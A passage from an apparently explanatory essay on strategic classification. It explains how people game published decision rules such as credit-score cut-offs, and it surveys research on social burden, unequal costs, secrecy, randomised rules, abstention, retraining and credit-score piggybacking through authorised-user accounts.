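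The test is good evidence that the method can cope with errors in the cost estimates. It is much weaker evidence about spam because the spammers were simulated. They followed the same best-response formula that the classifier was built to withstand, and Hardt and colleagues call the cost values "rather arbitrary".

### What the model takes for granted

The results above depend on the following assumptions:

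- Subjects know the rule exactly, and the assessor doesn't change it after they respond.
- The assessor knows how much each change costs.
- Everyone faces the same costs.
- Everyone wants to be accepted and values acceptance equally.
- Everyone finds the best response and carries it out.
- Changing a feature never changes the person's true quality.
- The assessor learns from past cases in which nobody had gamed.
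- The assessor cares only about the share of correct decisions.

The lender's cut-off of 650 depends on the assumption that raising a score costs 0.02 a point. If it costs 0.01, it is worthwhile for applicants to raise their scores by up to 100 points, and the new cut-off lets in everyone from 550 up, including the unqualified applicants between 550 and 599 whom it was meant to keep out. The assumption that past applicants had not adjusted their scores is also doubtful for an established lender, whose records come from people who were already responding to an earlier cut-off.

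Sundaram and colleagues drop the assumption that everyone wants the same result. Their example is a rule for deciding who got a virus test early in the Covid pandemic. People who could work from home wanted a test, while people who would lose pay in quarantine might prefer to avoid one. If preferences can differ in any way, finding the best linear rule (a weighted sum of features with a cut-off) is NP-hard even when a given change is equally hard for everyone. If the difficulty also varies with a person's starting point, their measure of how much data the assessor may need has no upper limit, even for rules with only two features.

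### What robust rules cost honest people

A lender who cares only about accuracy will choose 650. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, ask what this costs people who deserved a loan anyway. They define the *social burden* of a rule as the average, over all qualified people, of the least that each would have to spend to be accepted:

$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' :\, f(x')=1} c(x, x') \;\Big|\; \text{qualified}\Big]$$

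Suppose the scores of qualified applicants are spread evenly between 600 and 800. With a cut-off of 600, the burden is zero. With a cut-off of 650, a quarter of them have to raise their scores, at an average cost of 0.5, so the burden is 0.125 per qualified applicant.

Milli and colleagues prove that an assessor can't avoid this trade-off. As she raises the cut-off from the level that would be best without gaming, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, while the burden on qualified people never falls. Any rule more accurate than the naive one therefore places a greater burden on them. The proof assumes that people always bear some burden to look more qualified and none to look less qualified.

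The assessor can choose a cut-off below the peak. If the lender raises its cut-off by 25 points, to 625, it approves unqualified applicants from 575 up instead of from 550 up, which halves the number of bad loans if scores are evenly spread. The burden is about 0.03, a quarter of what it is at 650, because it grows with the square of the increase. With a higher cut-off, more people have to raise their scores, and they have to raise them by more.

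A lender might even stay at 625 out of self-interest. Half of the applicants who raise their scores to that cut-off are qualified, so a lender that considers both kinds of mistake equally bad gains nothing by rejecting them all. Milli and colleagues show that there is generally a range of such stable cut-offs, called Nash equilibria. The highest is best for a lender that commits to a cut-off in advance and foresees how applicants will respond, but all the others are easier on qualified people.

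They recommend that organisations distributing aid after a disaster compromise between a strict rule and a lenient one. The people in greatest need may find it very hard to change how they appear to a classifier, so a strict rule would hurt them, but a lenient one would let false claims use up the aid. They also suggest raising a cut-off gradually if people need time to learn how to game it, and mention romance novelists who used private chat groups to share methods for gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

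The social burden does not count the money that strict rules can save qualified borrowers. If a lender covers its losses on bad loans by charging higher interest, a lenient cut-off makes qualified borrowers pay more. Milli and colleagues mention another possible benefit to weigh against the burden, which is that the rule might lead unqualified people to become qualified, but their model excludes this.

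### When some people pay more than others

With a cut-off of 650, the lender makes no mistakes only if everyone pays 0.02 for each point they add to their score. Suppose a second group pays 0.04 a point, perhaps because its members have no relatives who could lend them the money to clear a card. They can afford to add only 25 points. The table shows the lender's mistakes in each group.

| Cut-off | Applicants who pay 0.02 a point | Applicants who pay 0.04 a point |
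|---|---|---|
| 600 | Lends to unqualified people at 550–599 | Lends to unqualified people at 575–599 |
| 625 | Lends to unqualified people at 575–599 | No mistakes |
| 650 | No mistakes | Refuses qualified people at 600–624 |

No single cut-off is right for both groups. A lender with a cut-off below 625 should raise it, because it is approving unqualified people from both groups, and a lender with a cut-off above 650 should lower it. Between 625 and 650, every mistake either favours the group that can raise its scores more easily or hurts the other group. At 640, for example, the lender approves unqualified applicants with starting scores of 590 or more in the first group and refuses qualified applicants with starting scores below 615 in the second.

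Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove this for a wide class of costs, however the lender weighs bad loans against wrongful refusals. The mistakes remain even if the lender knows both groups' costs exactly, so the guarantee from Hardt and colleagues no longer applies. Separate cut-offs would solve the problem, but lenders can rarely set a different standard for each group, especially if the groups differ in a legally protected trait such as race. Hu and colleagues also use "cost" to mean more than money. A $100 fee is a larger sacrifice for a poor applicant than for a rich one, so it can count as a higher cost.

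A higher cut-off can burden one group more than another even if raising a score is equally hard for both. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A larger share of these black borrowers would therefore have to raise their scores to meet a higher cut-off. The researchers assumed rather than measured how hard it is to gain a point, so their calculations show which group would bear more of the burden but not how large it is in practice.

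A lender that tries to even out costs by subsidising the group that pays more can leave applicants in both groups worse off. Suppose the lender starts with a cut-off of 625 and then pays half of that group's costs. Both groups now pay 0.02 a point, so the lender can raise the cut-off to 650 and make no mistakes. But an applicant from the subsidised group with a score of 610 used to pay 0.6 for a loan and now pays 0.8, and one at 625 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.5. Nobody in the subsidised group is better off, and in the other group some people lose loans and others pay more for them.

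Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can harm both groups in this way when the lender chooses the subsidy and the cut-off together to suit itself. They give several examples to show that such cases are not isolated, but they don't estimate how common they are. The harm comes from the higher cut-off. If the lender had started with a cut-off of 650 and kept it, the same subsidy would have let the qualified applicants between 600 and 624 get loans.

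### Rules that reward improvement

All of these results treat the money and effort that people spend on their features as waste. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an assessor can get people to spend effort on something useful instead. Their main example is a teacher who grades a student's test and homework and sees only the two marks. The student has limited time and can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework from the internet.

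Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, the student will cheat. If both count equally, the student will study, because an hour of studying adds 4 marks in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the teacher can also find weights that lead the student to study if extra effort brings diminishing returns.

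Now suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 mark to each. The student can get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes left over to raise them further. No choice of weights will make him study, nor will a more complicated rule under which higher marks never count against him.

In general, an assessor can induce a given kind of effort unless people can replace it with a combination of activities that takes less total effort and does at least as well on every feature. Whenever any rule of this type can induce the effort, a simple weighted sum of the features can too.

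This advice differs from that of the strategy-robust approach, which favours features that are hard to change. Kleinberg and Raghavan object that a rule nobody can influence also gives nobody a reason to improve. Their analysis favours a set of features that all improve with honest effort but that people would have to fake one by one. A review site could rank restaurants by their ratings and their number of visitors. An owner would have to pay for fake reviews and fake visits separately, but better food raises both measures.

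Rules can also encourage harmful behaviour that isn't cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's discussion of a tool that estimates the risk to children partly from their family's past use of public services. She argues that the tool may lead parents to avoid food stamps and public housing for fear of looking dangerous.

The grading example is more favourable to the assessor than a loan decision, because a student always wants a higher grade, whereas a borrower already above the cut-off gains nothing by improving further. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail rules, where people put in only enough effort to be reasonably sure of passing. It also allows for people who don't fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the features.

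### Why the assessor needs to know what causes what

Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher already knows that studying is useful and cheating is not, but other assessors may have to find out which kinds of effort help. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* gives the example of a software company that counts applicants' contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone can help write. Applicants who hear about this start to contribute more. The company has encouraged improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers simply tend to contribute more. Its past records could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

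Plausible guesses about causes can be wrong. Employers may reward punctuality because they expect it to raise productivity, but the paper cites evidence that it doesn't.

An assessor can encourage improvement without using only features that cause the quality she wants, which would be hard anyway. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, yet an exam makes people learn if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark. Whether a rule rewards improvement therefore depends on how hard different changes are to make, as well as on which features cause the quality. The paper measures improvement as the change in people's average quality after they respond to the rule. In its formal example, a rule raises average quality while using only a feature that has no effect on it, because people find it easier to change the feature together with its cause than to change the feature alone.

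The paper's main theorem is that designing rules to reward improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes. Anyone with a general method for designing such rules could work out which features cause which by applying it to a series of invented design problems. A similar result applies to the costs that Milli and colleagues assume, under which looking more qualified always costs more. To write down such costs for real features, an assessor also needs to know how those features are causally related.

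Assessors can still learn about causes by experiment. If the company doubles the weight on open-source work one year, applicants will contribute more for a reason that has nothing to do with their talent, and the company can check whether its new hires are better engineers. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes methods that learn from changes in published rules in roughly this way, but notes that they work only for predicting a number, not for a yes-or-no decision. Such experiments also take time, because the company has to wait to see how its new engineers perform.

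### Clerks and machines in the same formula

The classifier in the model does not have to be a machine. Parliament published a table of window tax rates, collectors applied it, and householders compared the tax on a tenth window with what the window was worth to them. The best-response formula describes their choice as well as it describes a loan applicant's. This supports the mechanism part of the precedent claim, at least for clerks who apply published tables. The model fits an interviewer with wide discretion less well, because she may treat the same answer differently from one week to the next.

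The support is limited because the formula is so general. A spammer might get past a filter by adding a character that no reader can see, a trick that would never have worked on a person sorting letters. The model treats this as a change of features that takes very little effort, the same kind of change as bricking up a window. The same formula can therefore describe two rules even if one is far easier to exploit.

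Any difference between a loan officer and an algorithm would show up in the cost of raising a score, which the theory takes as given. If each point costs 0.02, a cut-off of 600 lets in applicants with honest scores as low as 550; at 0.005 a point, it would let in those with scores as low as 400. Finding out whether replacing a loan officer with an algorithm lowers this cost requires observing what real applicants do and how much it costs them.

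## Theory and legal argument: whether secrecy, randomness or retraining prevents gaming

The precedent claim is about published, fixed rules, and most of the theory above assumes that applicants know the rule and that it does not change. Decision-makers could therefore try to prevent gaming by keeping the rule secret or changing it repeatedly. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy would work for long, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its past decisions. In Germany, people have donated their own data to a campaign to reverse-engineer the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

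### Hiding the rule

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, compare two lenders with the same strategy-robust rule. One publishes it. The other hides it, and applicants guess at it from the results of people they know. The *price of opacity* is the difference between the two lenders' error rates:

$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

Here *f* is the lender's rule and *f̂* is the applicants' guess. The first term is the share of wrong decisions when applicants best-respond to their guess but the lender applies the real rule. The second is the share when they best-respond to the real rule. If the first term is larger, the lender would have made fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

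Suppose the lender from the earlier example hides its cut-off of 650, and applicants come to believe that it is 640. Everyone with an honest score from 590 to 639 raises it to 640, and people between 640 and 649 do nothing. The lender refuses them all, including every qualified applicant with an honest score between 600 and 649. These are a quarter of the qualified if their scores are spread evenly from 600 to 800. The guess is wrong only about scores from 640 to 649, but it excludes this many people because it leads applicants with lower scores to stop in that range.

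A guess that is 10 points too high does less damage. If applicants believe the cut-off is 660, those with scores from 610 to 659 raise them to 660 and get the loan. Only the qualified applicants from 600 to 609 give up, about 5% of the total, although people from 650 to 659 raise their scores unnecessarily.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a decision rule causes more mistakes than publishing it whenever hiding it changes the decision for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. Suppose a lender's published rule is wrong about 5 applicants in 100, and hiding it changes the decision for 12. At most 5 of those changes can correct a mistake, so at least 7 must create one, and the lender makes at least 2 more mistakes than it would with the published rule. When hiding the rule changes fewer than twice as many decisions as the published rule gets wrong, it can either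 increase or reduce mistakes.

They also show that secrecy can change decisions only from acceptance to refusal. It can therefore help only by keeping out unqualified people, and a lender that has already raised its cut-off to 650 has none left to keep out. But secrecy can help a lender that uses the naive cut-off of 600. If that lender publishes the cut-off, it makes bad loans to everyone from 550 to 599. If it hides the cut-off and applicants guess 590, the unqualified ones raise their scores no further than 590. The lender then makes no mistakes, because it refuses them and accepts the qualified applicants, who don't have to do anything to get their loans.

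This is the traditional case for secrecy, and it holds in the model as long as applicants guess too low. If they guess exactly 600, the lender makes all the bad loans again. Secrecy also works badly with a raised cut-off, which relies on qualified applicants knowing what score they need.

Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, to simulate how much accuracy a lender loses by hiding its rule. Each simulated applicant guessed the rule from a sample of other applicants' features and results. When the samples were small, hiding the rule lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points, and the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a published rule. With 4,096 examples per applicant, the loss was still about four points. In a simpler simulation with one feature, the loss levelled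 off at around 30 points even though the applicants' guesses were almost perfect, because an applicant who aims exactly at the boundary can miss it by underestimating it very slightly.

Prosper also recorded which users were friends, so the researchers could let simulated applicants learn from their own contacts. One user would have got her loan if she had left her features unchanged. Almost all of her contacts had been refused, and what she inferred from their results led her to make changes that got her refused too. In this setting, secrecy favours people with many contacts, especially those who know someone the lender has approved.

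These figures come from simulated responses, and the simulation counted applicants as qualified if Prosper's risk score for them was good, whether or not they repaid. Real applicants who are unsure of a cut-off might aim above their best guess, and anyone who guessed it was 640 but aimed for 655 would get the loan.

If a lender knew its applicants would guess 640, it could account for that guess, and Ghalme and colleagues show that guarantees similar to those for published rules would then hold again. But hiding the rule usually makes it harder for the lender to predict what applicants will do.

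### Applicants who arrive one after another

When assessors revise their rules, people can still study the old ones. For example, universities in centralised admission systems often publish the previous year's cut-off scores, and applicants prepare for those. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model applicants who arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of all past rules. If the latest rule has a weight of 1, the one before it might have 0.9, the next 0.81, and so on. After each decision the assessor learns whether the applicant was qualified and may change the rule.

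Hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes in the worst case. Shao and colleagues give a method that limits the increase to roughly the product of two factors, and they prove that each factor is unavoidable in some cases. The first is the length of the applicants' memory, which is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in this example. The second is the largest number of different honest records that applicants could alter to look the same.

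The memory factor arises because a new rule has little effect on behaviour until it outweighs the old ones. The other factor arises because the assessor loses information when applicants don't know the rule. An applicant who knows the rule and can't meet it has no reason to change anything, so the assessor sees her true record. One who doesn't know the rule may alter her record and still fail to meet it. If 20 different true records could have led to the one she submits, the assessor learns much less from finding out that it misjudged her.

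The analysis assumes that one of the candidate rules would classify everyone correctly. An assessor that always used this rule would make no mistakes, whether or not it announced the rule. In this model, then, the harm from secrecy occurs while the assessor is still learning.

### Drawing the rule at random

A lender might toss a coin for each applicant to choose between cut-offs of 600 and 650, and tell applicants the odds but not the result. Reaching 600 then gives an applicant a 50% chance of a loan, and going on to 650 adds the other 50%. Unqualified applicants from 575 up raise their scores to 600 and get a loan half the time. Qualified applicants from 600 to 624 don't find it worthwhile to go on to 650, so they are refused half the time. Randomness halves how far people will raise their scores to game the rule. But the lender makes as many mistakes as it would with a published cut-off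 of 625, and half of them are now refusals of people who would have repaid, whereas a published cut-off of 650 would produce no mistakes.

Randomness is more useful to an assessor that doesn't yet know the right rule, and it works better if the assessor announces the result of each random draw before people respond. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) builds on a 2023 result by Ahmadi and colleagues. If the draw stays hidden, the assessor may keep making more mistakes per person than the best fixed rule would, by a constant amount, however many people it assesses. Announcing the draw allows it to bring that excess down towards zero.

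One of their methods shows the purpose of the randomness. The assessor starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is always right. For most applicants, it draws a rule at random from those it has not yet ruled out. Occasionally it announces that it will accept the next applicant whatever her record. She then has no reason to change anything, so the assessor sees her true features, later learns whether she was qualified, and rules out every rule that would have misjudged her. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants, it would accept about one applicant in 38 this way. A lender using this method would have to make some bad loans to see applicants' true features.

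Hutton and colleagues also find a limit to the benefit of randomness. Suppose an assessor would need at most 5 mistakes to find the right rule if nobody gamed, and an applicant can turn her record into any of 100 others. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method without randomness makes about 500 mistakes in the worst case. A randomised method's worst case is about 100 mistakes after 2,000 applicants, but about 500 after 50,000, and from then on randomness gives no better guarantee.

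If no candidate rule is perfect, the paper's best method still approaches the accuracy of the best fixed rule as quickly as any method could if nobody gamed. To do so, it sometimes has to use a rule that isn't a candidate, such as accepting everyone.

### Declining to decide

An assessor can also send doubtful cases to manual review instead of deciding them immediately. Suppose the lender keeps its cut-off of 600 but reviews every applicant whose score is less than 50 points away from it, and applicants under review get nothing. Qualified applicants from 600 up raise their scores to 650 to avoid the review. Unqualified applicants between 550 and 599 can't raise theirs that far, so they leave their scores alone and end up under review. Without the review band, the lender would have given all of them loans. If a review costs a fifth as much as a wrong decision, the band cuts the lender's losses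 by four-fifths.

Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) prove in *When In Doubt, Abstain* that the option to abstain, used optimally, never leaves the assessor worse off, because the assessor can always choose not to use it. They also find that abstention can deter gaming, especially by less qualified people, if changing a feature takes considerable but not prohibitive money or effort.

The benefit in the example depends on keeping the cut-off at 600. A lender that could raise it to 650 would make no mistakes and pay for no reviews. Abstention is therefore most valuable to an assessor that can't alter its classifier, perhaps because it bought the classifier from another company. The benefit also depends on an undecided case being worth nothing to the applicant. If reviewers approve some of the cases they see, an unqualified applicant may aim for the review band and try to persuade the reviewer rather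 than fool the model.

### Retraining

A lender that sees more defaults just above its cut-off may refit its model on the new data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* when using them changes the outcomes they are meant to predict. In each round of *retraining*, the assessor chooses the model that would have done best on the data people produced in response to the last one:

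$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)} \big[\, \ell(z; \theta) \,\big]$$

Here *θₜ* is the model in use, *D(θₜ)* is the distribution of data it produces, and *ℓ* measures the error. A model is *performatively stable* if refitting it on the data it produces gives the same model.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on how strongly people react. Suppose a lender's applicants initially pad their scores by 20 points on average, and each year the lender retrains its model to deduct the previous year's average padding from everyone's score. If each point deducted leads applicants to add another half point, the padding goes from 20 to 30, 35 and 37.5, and settles at 40. The deduction also settles at 40, so retraining no longer changes the model. If each point deducted leads them to add a full point, the padding goes from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 and keeps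 growing, so the deduction is always 20 points too small.

Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges on a single stable model if the measure of error is smooth and curved enough, and if the data change little enough when the model changes. If the data change more than that, retraining may never converge. A count of right and wrong decisions is not a smooth measure of error, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a lender's cut-off.

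A stable model may not be the best one. Suppose the lender starts with a cut-off of 600 and refits every year, assuming each time that applicants will not react. In the first year, nearly everyone with a recorded score of exactly 600 is an unqualified person who has moved there, so the lender raises the cut-off to 601. Applicants then move to 601, and the lender raises the cut-off to 602. After 25 rounds it reaches 625, one of the stable cut-offs discussed earlier, and stops there, although a cut-off of 650 would have prevented every mistake.

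Retraining could even undo a good rule. At a cut-off of 650, the lender's files contain no scores between 600 and 649, so a cut-off of 600 would fit them just as well. If the lender ignored the reason for this gap and chose 600, the unqualified applicants would return and the cut-off would start to rise again.

Each round also takes as long as the assessor needs to find out whether its decisions were right. A lender may wait a year or more for borrowers to default, while email users can report spam within minutes.

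### Moves and countermoves

Legal scholars argue about the same remedies as they apply to real institutions. Bambauer and Zarsky list four strategies open to the people being assessed. They can alter the input, as with the invented salary, or alter their conduct, as with the gamed card balance. They can avoid the assessor, like drivers who take a longer route on New Year's Eve to escape police checkpoints. They can also obfuscate, by flooding the assessor with misleading data. In 2016, for example, more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, amid rumours that the police were using check-ins to identify protesters.

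Designers can respond to gaming by hiding the model and making it harder for outsiders to test, as search engines and mail providers do. They can also add features or randomness, change the model often, collect data from more sources, or rely on features that people can't easily change.

Bambauer and Zarsky illustrate these moves with guidelines for American highway police. Officers looking for drug couriers were to watch for a key ring with only one key, bags from fast-food restaurants and an air freshener. A drug ring that learns the list can tell its drivers to carry more keys and clean the car. It could also pay a petrol station to give away air fresheners, so that innocent drivers match the description. The police can respond by watching bridges, which are hard to avoid, or by using dogs to detect a smell that some drugs inevitably give off. But they can't keep their grounds for suspicion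 secret, because they have to document them for most stops and searches. Constitutional law also bars them from using random stops to confuse smugglers. Some assessors therefore can't use secrecy or randomness, even where they would work.

The theory supports the dogs and the bridges more than secrecy, because the first two make it harder for the guilty in particular to look innocent. Better measurement has the same effect. After people strapped Fitbits to pets and machines, manufacturers made the devices better at distinguishing a person's steps from other movements, which also reduced accidental overcounting.

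Bambauer and Zarsky regard complexity, frequent changes, secrecy and extra data as innate features of machine learning, so they expect designers to turn to these first. Frequent changes seem to conflict with their view that consistency makes machines easier to game, but a model is still a fixed rule between refits. Refitting helps only under the conditions described above.

They also warn against making too much of the errors caused by gaming. Every way of telling people apart makes mistakes, so they think human and machine rules should be compared on overall accuracy, with the errors from gaming included. A machine that people often game could still be more accurate than the clerk it replaced.

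### When gaming is feasible

Cofone and Strandburg wrote against a blanket argument for secrecy that they found throughout government and business. The American tax authority, for instance, hides the scores it uses to select returns for audit, on the ground that disclosure would help people evade tax. Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if three conditions hold:

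1. The rule relies on a proxy that is only loosely tied to what the assessor wants to know.
2. Decision subjects can alter the proxy, understand the rule well enough to know what to alter, and gain more from a better decision than the change costs them.
3. The change leads to a wrong decision.

The first condition depends on what counts as a tight proxy. A proxy can correlate closely with a quality in past data and still be easy to change, like the number of books in a family's home. Cofone and Strandburg give a similar exception, a gang's meeting place that predicts drug dealing well until the gang learns that the police are watching and goes elsewhere. The condition agrees with the theory if a tight proxy is one that people without the quality find hard to acquire. But it then overlaps heavily with the second condition, and an assessor can't check it by looking at correlations alone.

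For the second condition, they rely partly on the complexity of trained models, which doesn't always help. If a score is a weighted sum of 50 features and an applicant is 20 points short, she may only have to pay off one credit card to gain 25 points, and can ignore the other 49 features. Complexity protects a model better if the effect of one feature depends on the others, or if applicants can't tell which feature will help.

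Cofone and Strandburg's point about partial knowledge is stronger. People have less reason to make a change if they aren't sure it will work, so disclosing the features without their weights discourages gaming. Cofone and Strandburg recommend partial disclosure because it still lets the public challenge an unfair criterion. But the uncertainty also discourages qualified people. If applicants think that raising a score to 650 has only an even chance of getting them the loan, they will try to raise their scores by at most 25 points, and qualified applicants between 600 and 624 will give up. Partial disclosure is therefore safer with a rule that honest people can pass without changing anything. An assessor that has raised its standard to offset gaming has a reason to disclose exactly what the standard is.

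The theory strongly supports the third condition, since a published cut-off of 650 leads many people to change their scores but causes no wrong decisions. Cofone and Strandburg define harmful gaming as behaviour that makes a proxy less informative and so leads to worse decisions or extra screening. Their definition leaves out the money or effort qualified applicants put into reaching 650, which Milli and colleagues count as a social burden. Disclosure could pass Cofone and Strandburg's test and still burden the people it is meant to help.

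Cofone and Strandburg rely mostly on examples to support their claim that only a narrow range of rules can be gamed. They say that since 2008 Canadian banks have disclosed how they assess mortgage risk, with no apparent gaming, because applicants can't game income, employment or liquid assets. They cite no measurements, and an applicant whose brother lends her money would have more liquid assets for as long as she kept the cash. Their argument is most convincing for parole, because prisoners can't change their past arrests and few people would plan their lives around a risk score. It is least convincing for websites and spammers, who can easily change their content and try again after each failure. Cofone and Strandburg quote two other scholars who make a similar distinction between credit scores and search rankings.

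They also point out that assessors have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. A software company that screens applicants by their magazine subscriptions is using a weak proxy that is easy to fake. It can hide the proxy and cite the threat of gaming, or it can switch to grades in software engineering courses, a criterion it can publish and check against transcripts. Using grades also gives applicants a reason to study. But secrecy protects the company from critics as well as from gamers, so its claim that it needs secrecy is weak evidence that it does.

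An interviewer with wide discretion combines several of the remedies discussed here. She doesn't publish her rule and may not know it herself. She applies it differently from one day to the next and can revise it at any time. Candidates can still game her decisions by asking people she has hired what impressed her, much as the simulated borrowers learned from their friends. A good candidate who knows nobody at the firm may prepare for the wrong things.

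## Credit records: how borrowers and loan officers game scores

American credit-scoring companies disclose about as much as Cofone and Strandburg recommend. They publish which features they use and roughly how much each one matters, but keep the formula secret. The best-known score, FICO, has existed in its current form since 1989. Like its competitors, it ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. A scoring model might predict whether a borrower will be 90 days late on any account within the next 18 months.

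According to *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), consumers have a legal right to know the main factors behind their scores, and the law lets scoring companies use only what is in a person's credit report. That rule excludes salary, occupation and employer, so a borrower can't raise her score by claiming to have a better job.

*Credit Scores* (2024) takes its percentages from the companies' consumer websites. Payment history accounts for 35% of the variation in scores, amounts owed for 30% and the length of a person's credit history for 15%. The mix of credit types and new borrowing account for 10% each. A borrower can't work out from these figures how many points she would gain by paying off a particular card. The paper also fits its own model of default, in which length of history accounts for only 9% of the variation and amounts owed for 50%. If that model is right, conventional scores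 reward a long history more than its value in predicting default justifies.

The only honest way to lengthen a credit history is to wait, but for several decades Americans have also been able to do it by acquiring someone else's history.

### A rule for wives, and what strangers did with it

An *authorised user* is someone who may use another person's credit card without being liable for the debt. In the early 1970s, women complained to the Federal Reserve that they couldn't get credit because lenders reported couples' joint accounts in the husband's name alone. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. The Federal Reserve's Regulation B, which put the act into effect the following year, requires lenders to report an account for a spouse who is an authorised user on it, and to consider it when that spouse applies for credit.

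*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes how this protection became a loophole. Lenders generally reported every authorised user to the credit bureaus without noting which ones were spouses, so scoring companies couldn't distinguish spouses from other users. FICO traditionally gave accounts on which someone was an authorised user the same weight as accounts she held herself. Each account's whole history also appeared on her file, including the years before she became an authorised user.

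In 2007 firms began to sell places on strangers' credit card accounts. The buyer paid a fee, and the firm passed part of it to a cardholder with a good record, who added the buyer as an authorised user. The buyer received neither the card nor its number, so she couldn't spend anything. This practice, known as piggybacking, is gaming in the narrow sense used here. The buyer's file accurately shows that she is an authorised user on an old, well-managed account, but her income and habits have not changed.

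Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO score, responded by giving less weight to authorised users' accounts. A competing score, VantageScore, leaves them out. By 2010 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had taken no action against the firms that sold the places.

### How much a bought account could add

Avery and colleagues, all at the Federal Reserve, had about 300,000 credit records from June 2003, with follow-up to the end of 2004. They couldn't use a commercial formula, so they built their own model by imitating the industry's methods. It scores people from 0 to 100 by rank, so someone with a score of 25 ranks above a quarter of the population.

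They then added an imaginary account to each of the 232,467 records that their model could score. The account was 16 years old and had a credit limit of $15,000, a perfect payment record and a balance of $1. Its age and limit were each at the 90th percentile because the researchers wanted to estimate close to the most a buyer could gain. The average score rose by 6.9 points. The gain varied with the starting score, as shown in this table, which is based on data from Avery and colleagues.

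| Starting score | Average change after adding the account |
|---|---|
| 0 | +7.0 |
| 6 | +10.2 |
| 24 | +4.5 |
| 43 | +12.7 |
| 61 | +10.5 |
| 80 | +4.6 |
| 100 | −1.5 |

The dip at 24 is near the boundary between subprime borrowers, whom lenders consider poor risks, and the near-prime group above them. Even so, more than a quarter of the subprime borrowers moved up to near-prime, and more than a third of near-prime borrowers became prime.

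How much a bought account raised a person's score depended more on her existing record than on her starting score. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points on average, and those with no more than two accounts of their own went from 44.6 to 64.0. People with more than ten accounts gained only 3.5 points. Bought accounts also did little for people with bad records. Only 7.9% of subprime borrowers who had been late at least twice in the past two years reached the near-prime range.

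Ordinary cards add much less. LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, examined about 5,000 people with scores between 620 and 659 whom someone had added to a card in the winter of 2024–25. Their average score rose from 639 a month before they were added to 642 three months after, even though the share of their credit limits in use had fallen sharply. Where that share rose instead, scores fell by an average of 34 points. The comparison has no control group, so other changes in people's finances could account for some of these movements, but it suggests that a well-meaning relative with a heavily used card can lower a person's score.

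### Whether to drop the information

If authorised-user accounts are so easy to buy, a scoring company might ignore them. Avery and colleagues tested this by refitting their model without them. They measured predictive power with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. This is the widest gap, at any cut-off score, between the share of defaulters and the share of non-defaulters who score below it. For example, if a cut-off would refuse 77% of the people who later default and 20% of those who don't, the gap is 57 percentage points. The model's KS statistic was 57.1 with the authorised-user accounts and 57.0 without them.

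The loss of 0.1 from closing the loophole looks small, but it was measured on records from 2003, four years before firms began selling places. Most authorised users were probably relatives then, so the test doesn't estimate the damage that buyers do. Once enough people buy places, dropping the accounts might make the model more accurate.

Authorised-user accounts improved predictions more for people with short or thin credit files, who also have the most to gain from buying access to one. Among authorised users with no more than two accounts of their own, scores fell by an average of 5.2 points when Avery and colleagues refitted the model without the information. Giving the accounts a lower weight, as Fair Isaac did, has a milder form of the same drawback, because honest students lose points along with fraudulent buyers. Avery and colleagues did not test this approach.

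Married women, for whom the Federal Reserve wrote the rule, would lose little. They were more likely than married men to be authorised users (54% against 43%), but by 2003 they had nearly the same number of accounts of their own, about 16.7 each. Their average score fell by less than a point in the refitted model.

Nobody knows how many people buy places, because buyers are difficult if not impossible to identify from the bureaus' data, according to Avery and colleagues. The market did outlive the change to FICO. In *Authorized User Marketplaces*, Blumenfeld (2019) describes buying a place as one of the most common ways people inflate their scores. He is a founder of SentiLink, which sells fraud detection to lenders, so he benefits if the problem looks large, but he also sees applications that academic researchers don't.

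### Nepo credit

Most authorised users don't pay a stranger to add them to a card. Parents add their children, and credit bureaus tell them it helps. Experian says in *Will Being an Authorized User Help My Credit?* that the arrangement can give someone a "jump-start" in building a credit history.

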